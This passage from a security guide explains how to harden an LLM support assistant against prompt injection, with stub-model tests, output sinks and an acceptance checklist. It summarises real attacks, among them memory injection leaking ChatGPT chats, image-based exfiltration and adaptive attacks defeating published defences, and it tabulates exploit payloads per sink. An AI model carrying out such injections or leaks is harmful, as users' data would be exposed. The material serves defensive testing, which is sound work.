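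The best remedy is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, so a developer who used to see 50 a day would see 8. Claude Code can run commands freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs something outside. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandbox with network access can still leak data.

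An attacker can also wear reviewers down by flooding them with requests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) proposes a fixed limit on approvals, enforced in code. It also hypothesises that human review helps only after a rule in code has already dealt with most actions.

### Prompts that inform a decision

Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, but only 3% of its requests to run a particular command. They probably reject many of the plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections still suggest that people read prompts about things they understand and care about.

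| Likely to be clicked through | Gives the person something to decide |
|---|---|
| "Allow the assistant to send an email?" | The recipient, the full text, and a note that the address came from the customer's message and is not on file |
| "Allow network access?" | The exact data, the site that would receive them, and whether the shop has used that site before |
| "Trust this email?" | A list of the actions that the email would set off |
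| "Run this command?", many times a day | One question when the work is about to leave the sandbox |

The application should build the confirmation prompt from the actual values of the tool call. If the model writes the description, an attacker who has steered it can make a theft sound routine. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the prompt also include labels showing where the data came from, since an attacker can't alter them. These details don't help if the user can't interpret them, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's warning on unverified links.

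People are also more careful when a mistake would affect someone else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving each action when Claude reviews a colleague's code. The shop's staff have a similar reason to read each reply, because they are sending it to a customer. The shop can check whether they do by logging how long each approval takes and how often staff edit the draft. If staff approve hundreds of drafts in a row without changes, taking a second each, the approval step no longer protects anyone.

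### Exceptions

People who can't get an exception to a restriction look for a way around it, and the exceptions they make for themselves tend to be broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

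Suppose staff who handle warranty claims need the assistant to write to a kettle manufacturer, which the rule on replies forbids. The shop could let the assistant write to any supplier, but a narrower exception meets the same need:

```python
EXCEPTIONS = [
    {"recipient": "repairs@kettles.example",
     "case_type": "warranty",
     "owner": "head of returns",
     "expires": date(2027, 3, 31)},
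]
```

The code permits one recipient for one type of case, and staff still approve each message. A named role owns the exception, so someone is accountable for it and can explain why it exists. The code checks the expiry date, so the exception ends even if everyone has forgotten it. To renew it, the owner must show from the logs that staff still use it. If several teams request the same exception, the rule is probably missing a legitimate case, and the developer should correct the rule instead.

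### When a risk is worth accepting

Some fixes cost more than the harm they prevent. In the example above, the strict level would take 18.5 more hours a week than the middle one, or 962 hours a year. At £20 an hour, that is £19,240. If a misleading reply costs the shop £500 on average to put right, the strict level would have to prevent at least 39 such replies a year to pay for itself. The shop only has to judge whether 39 is plausible, given that staff read every reply before it goes out. It doesn't need to predict how often attackers will try.

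This reasoning works because the limits on case sessions and refunds already contain the damage. It would not justify leaving a vulnerability that could expose the whole customer database, because a single incident could cost more than years of saved time are worth. Customers would also bear much of that harm, even though the savings went to the shop.

The right choice also depends on how likely an attack is and on what users would do otherwise. For example, the features lost in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode are easier to justify for users who are more likely to be attacked. Anthropic considers auto mode's 17% miss rate a large improvement for users who would otherwise have turned off all permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who review each action carefully.

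An accepted risk needs the same record as an exception, with a scope, an owner and an end date. The shop's decision depends on its refund limit and on staff reading the replies, so the owner should reconsider the decision if the shop raises the limit or lets the assistant send replies by itself.

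## Testing a fix and keeping it in force

Once the shop has a rule for every sink, someone has to check that the rules work. A good way is to remove the model and feed output an attacker would choose straight into the application. This is better than emailing attacks to the assistant, because if nothing happens then, the model may have refused and the rule may never have run.

### Assuming that the attacker controls the model

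Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, advises architects to treat the model as a threat actor, a party that may attack the system. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, build this assumption into formal definitions of privacy. Their adversary can effectively control everything the model outputs, but not the ordinary code that encrypts the data. Prompt injection gives an attacker at most full control of the output, so a sink that is safe against this adversary is safe however the injection is worded.

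To test a sink this way, the tester replaces the model with a stub, a few lines of code that return whatever the tester has written:

```python
class StubModel:
    def __init__(self, tool, arguments):
        self.call = (tool, arguments)

    def next_step(self, conversation):
        return self.call    # ignores the conversation

def test_order_from_another_case():
    model = StubModel("look_up_order", {"order_number": BENS_ORDER})
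    assert run_step(model, open_case=ANNAS_CASE).rows == []

def test_order_from_the_open_case():
    model = StubModel("look_up_order", {"order_number": ANNAS_ORDER})
    assert len(run_step(model, open_case=ANNAS_CASE).rows) == 1
```

The second test is a control. Without it, a broken lookup tool that never returned anything would pass. A second control is to remove the fix in a test copy and check that the first test then fails. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) records its tests in a similar way. In one, an instruction planted in an agent's memory should change the agent's actions only when the defence is off, and legitimate memories should still work.

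The stub has to sit where the application first receives the model's reply, so that the test runs all the real code after that point. If a second model screens the output, the tester also replaces it with a stub that approves everything.

With a stub, the tester also doesn't have to write a successful attack. The testing firm AppSec Labs lists several things it needs from a client before it can test output handling, including a reliable way to influence the output, usually a working injection. With a stub, the shop's developers can run the same tests themselves, and the tests still work after the model is updated.

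### What a pass against the real model is worth

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence used delimiters to mark off trusted text in the prompt, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

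Short tests mislead for the same reason. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, most defences looked strong after 25 rounds, including some that broke later.

Results also depend on which attacks the testers include. In July 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published that September, reports a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 1.0%, but Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

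Even for a single attack that never changes, a run of failures proves less than it seems to. If the attack succeeds with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 trials, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095, or 9.5%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication use a shortcut, which is to divide 3 by the number of operations. The shortcut works well for more than 30 trials.

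| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to each result of zero in the TicketOracle experiment. An attack with a true success rate of 9.5% would have a 78% chance of working at least once in 15 emails. An attacker who rewords the email after each failure may do better, and the formula doesn't account for this.

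Most stub tests don't need the formula, because ordinary code gives the same result each time. One run per case is enough unless timing matters, as it does with streamed answers. If the shop has 40 hostile outputs to test, showing that each succeeds less than 1% of the time by attacking the real model would take 40 × 299 = 11,960 trials. Testing them with the stub takes 40 runs and no calls to the model.

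The tester may not have chosen the right 40 hostile outputs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that passing a test that lacks adaptive attacks does not certify a defence as robust, and a list of hostile outputs has the same limit. The tester can reduce the risk by generating variations automatically and reading the code that enforces each rule. Attack prompts are still useful for finding sinks that the inventory missed and for measuring harms that no sink can block, such as a false statement about a refund.

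### Test cases and the evidence for each

An assistant's answer is poor evidence of whether an attack worked, because it can look harmless even after a successful one, as it usually did in the Silent Egress experiment. In their blind attack, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian instead read a server log that recorded whether the forbidden request had arrived. The tester should likewise look for an effect at the sink.

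| Sink | What the stub returns | What proves that the hole is open |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, images | An image on the tester's server, in every notation the parser accepts | A request in that server's log |
| Browser, scripts | A harmless script that would change the page's title | The new title |
| Browser, links | A link to an unlisted site | A clickable link |
| Database | A value containing a quotation mark; another customer's order number | A changed row, a different command in the database's log, or another customer's data |
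| Shell | A search phrase that resembles an option or a second command | A new process or file |
| File system | A path, and a symbolic link, that lead outside the folder | The contents of a marked file outside the folder, or a new file there |
| Network client | The tester's server; a private address; a permitted page that redirects | A request or name lookup that reaches a forbidden destination |
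| Mail server | A recipient who is not on file | A message in that test mailbox |
| Log viewer | Text with control codes | Unescaped control codes in the log file |
| Spreadsheet | A case summary that looks like a formula | A calculated result in the cell |

These tests belong in a copy of the system with invented customers, because a successful test may delete something.

The tester's server isn't on any allow-list, so a blocked request to it shows only that the list is switched on. To test whether a redirect can get past the list, the tester temporarily adds a second server to it and has that server redirect to the first. A permitted service that fetches URLs, as Bing's image search did, needs a separate test.

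When two rules protect the same sink, one can hide a fault in the other. If the chat's markdown check lets an image through, the Content Security Policy blocks it and the tester's server receives nothing. The tester should therefore test the markdown check with the policy off, the policy with the markdown check off, and then both together.

Testing streamed answers takes more runs. The stub sends the same answer in two pieces, split at a different point each time, and then one character at a time. A 200-character answer can be split at 199 points, and a program can test them all quickly. The tester watches for requests throughout, because in SearchLeak the request went out before the answer was complete.

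The tester has to run each test in every client that displays answers, including desktop and phone apps, and on every copy that leaves the chat. The tester opens an exported file in the spreadsheet program that staff use, and pastes an answer into the staff messaging program to see whether a preview service contacts the server.

### How ChatGPT's new apps shipped without the check

ChatGPT's iPhone app remained vulnerable to data leaks through images because each client had to run the url_safe check itself. Embrace The Red suggested that OpenAI may have chosen this design to stream answers quickly. In 2024, OpenAI released Mac and Android apps with the same vulnerability.

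By then, ChatGPT could also store memories and use them in later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Johann Rehberger used a web page to plant an instruction in that memory. The Mac app then sent him everything the user typed and every reply, even in new conversations. He reported the full attack in June 2024, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September, nine months after it fixed the web client. Users had to install the new version to be protected. The fix stopped the app from sending data out through images, but a web page could still write to the memory.

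A post on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) reports that Anthropic fixed a leak similar to OpenAI's in Claude's iPhone app, and that phone apps often have image leaks.

Known flaws can also go unfixed. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger found that some url_safe bypasses he had reported in October 2024 still worked. A team can keep track of reported flaws by writing a test for each one that fails until someone fixes it, and keeping the test afterwards.

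OpenAI's newer index of public addresses could have the same problem of uneven adoption. Rehberger, writing on Embrace The Red, calls this a typical engineering challenge that he has often seen in his own work.

### Changes that undo a fix

A fix can stop working even though nobody has touched its code.

| Change | What can go wrong | How the team can notice |
|---|---|---|
| A new client | It displays answers without the checks | Run every browser test on it before release |
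| A parser upgrade | The parser accepts a new notation, or its defaults change | Rerun the tests on every update, including small ones |
| A new tool, perhaps from an updated MCP server | Output reaches a sink that isn't in the inventory | Compare the tools on offer with a saved list, and stop the application from starting if they differ |
| A permitted service starts to fetch or redirect to other addresses | It can pass data to an attacker | Put the five questions about each permitted site again on a schedule |
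| A permitted domain lapses | Someone else buys it | Look up its owner and expiry date every month |

The last two happen outside the company, so tests that run only when a developer changes the code will miss them. The shop can run all the tests every night and send any failure to a named person.

### One component for all output

Sending all model output through one shared component on the server fixes uneven coverage. For the shop, this component calls the model, applies the markdown rules and passes only checked output to the clients. If the shop later builds a phone app, the app gets the same protection as the browser. A fix to the component also reaches people who haven't updated their app.

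The disadvantage of a shared component is that a mistake in it affects every client at once, and an urgent feature may have to wait for the team that maintains it. The app still needs its own tests, because it might turn checked plain text back into a link or load a preview.

Developers will sometimes bypass the shared component, usually because they don't know about it. A build check can catch this by failing whenever another file imports the model's client library or the markdown renderer. The check takes only a few lines of code, but it misses programs that contact the model provider directly. The shop can prevent that by giving the provider's key only to the shared component and blocking the provider's address for everything else.

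A more thorough build check traces data from each model call to the sinks. Ordinary analysis tools do this poorly because no code describes what happens inside the model. According to *Sightline* (2026), they either lose track of the data at the call or assume that every input influences the whole output. The second approach overstates the flow, because in model calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects, 12–14% of placeholders (the slots in a prompt that a program fills in) did not affect the output. A tool that leaves out such inputs will raise fewer false alarms but may miss a real flow, so *Sightline* argues that the tool's miss rate must also be stated.

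*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tries to predict which placeholders can carry an attacker's text through the model to a dangerous sink. Such predictions help a team decide which of many old flaws to fix first. The shop's build check doesn't need them, because it treats the whole output as attacker-controlled. It only has to report any path that runs from a model call to a sink without passing through the shared component.

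### An acceptance checklist for the support assistant

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 testable requirements at three levels, and its wiki suggests audit steps and evidence for each. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, including those that process personal data, like the shop's. The checklist below is much shorter and covers only the support assistant's sinks.

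Brauchler recommends giving testers the design documents, the prompts, the expected data formats and the names of the systems on either side of the model. Otherwise, they spend paid time working these out from slow and inconsistent answers.

| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory is complete | The tool list from the running application, and a list of everything that reads stored answers | A design diagram |
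| Removed tools are gone | The rejected call when the stub tries "delete message", and the mail account's permissions | A prompt that forbids the tool |
| "Look up order" stays within the open case | An empty result for another customer's order, the fixed command in the database's log, and the database role's permissions | A statement that the team uses prepared statements |
| Replies go only to the address on file, after approval | The test mailboxes after the stub names someone else, and the approval screen that staff saw | A transcript in which the model refused |
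| "Track parcel" contacts only couriers | The proxy's log for an order from another case and for a courier page that redirects elsewhere | The allow-list by itself |
| The chat loads no outside images and runs no planted scripts | The tester's server log and the page after whole and streamed answers, with the Content Security Policy off, plus a control run in which the attacks work | A screenshot without a picture |
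| Every response includes the Content Security Policy | Headers from a normal page, an error page and a very long answer | The policy in a configuration file |
| The servers and the chart machine can't contact other addresses | Failed connections and name lookups from each, made by an ordinary program | A list of firewall rules |
| The manual search stays in its folder | Results for a phrase that resembles an option, and for a path and a link that lead outside | A list of blocked characters |
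| Logs, exports and pasted answers are safe | The log file's raw contents, the export opened in the staff's spreadsheet program, and the tester's server log after pasting | A test of the chat page alone |
| Nothing goes round the shared component | A failed build after someone deliberately tried it, and a list of programs that hold the model provider's key | A coding guideline |
| Ordinary work still succeeds | Passing control tests, and the number of legitimate tasks blocked last month | An absence of complaints |
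| Exceptions and accepted risks end on time | Their owners and end dates, and a test with the clock set past an exception's end date | A promise to review them |
| The tests still run | The date and result of the last nightly run, and the name of whoever receives failures | A report from the launch |

A reviewer with little time can pick three lines, ask a developer to remove each fix in the test copy, and check whether the matching test fails. If a test still passes, its earlier passes were not evidence that the fix worked, and the developer has to repair the test before anyone relies on it.
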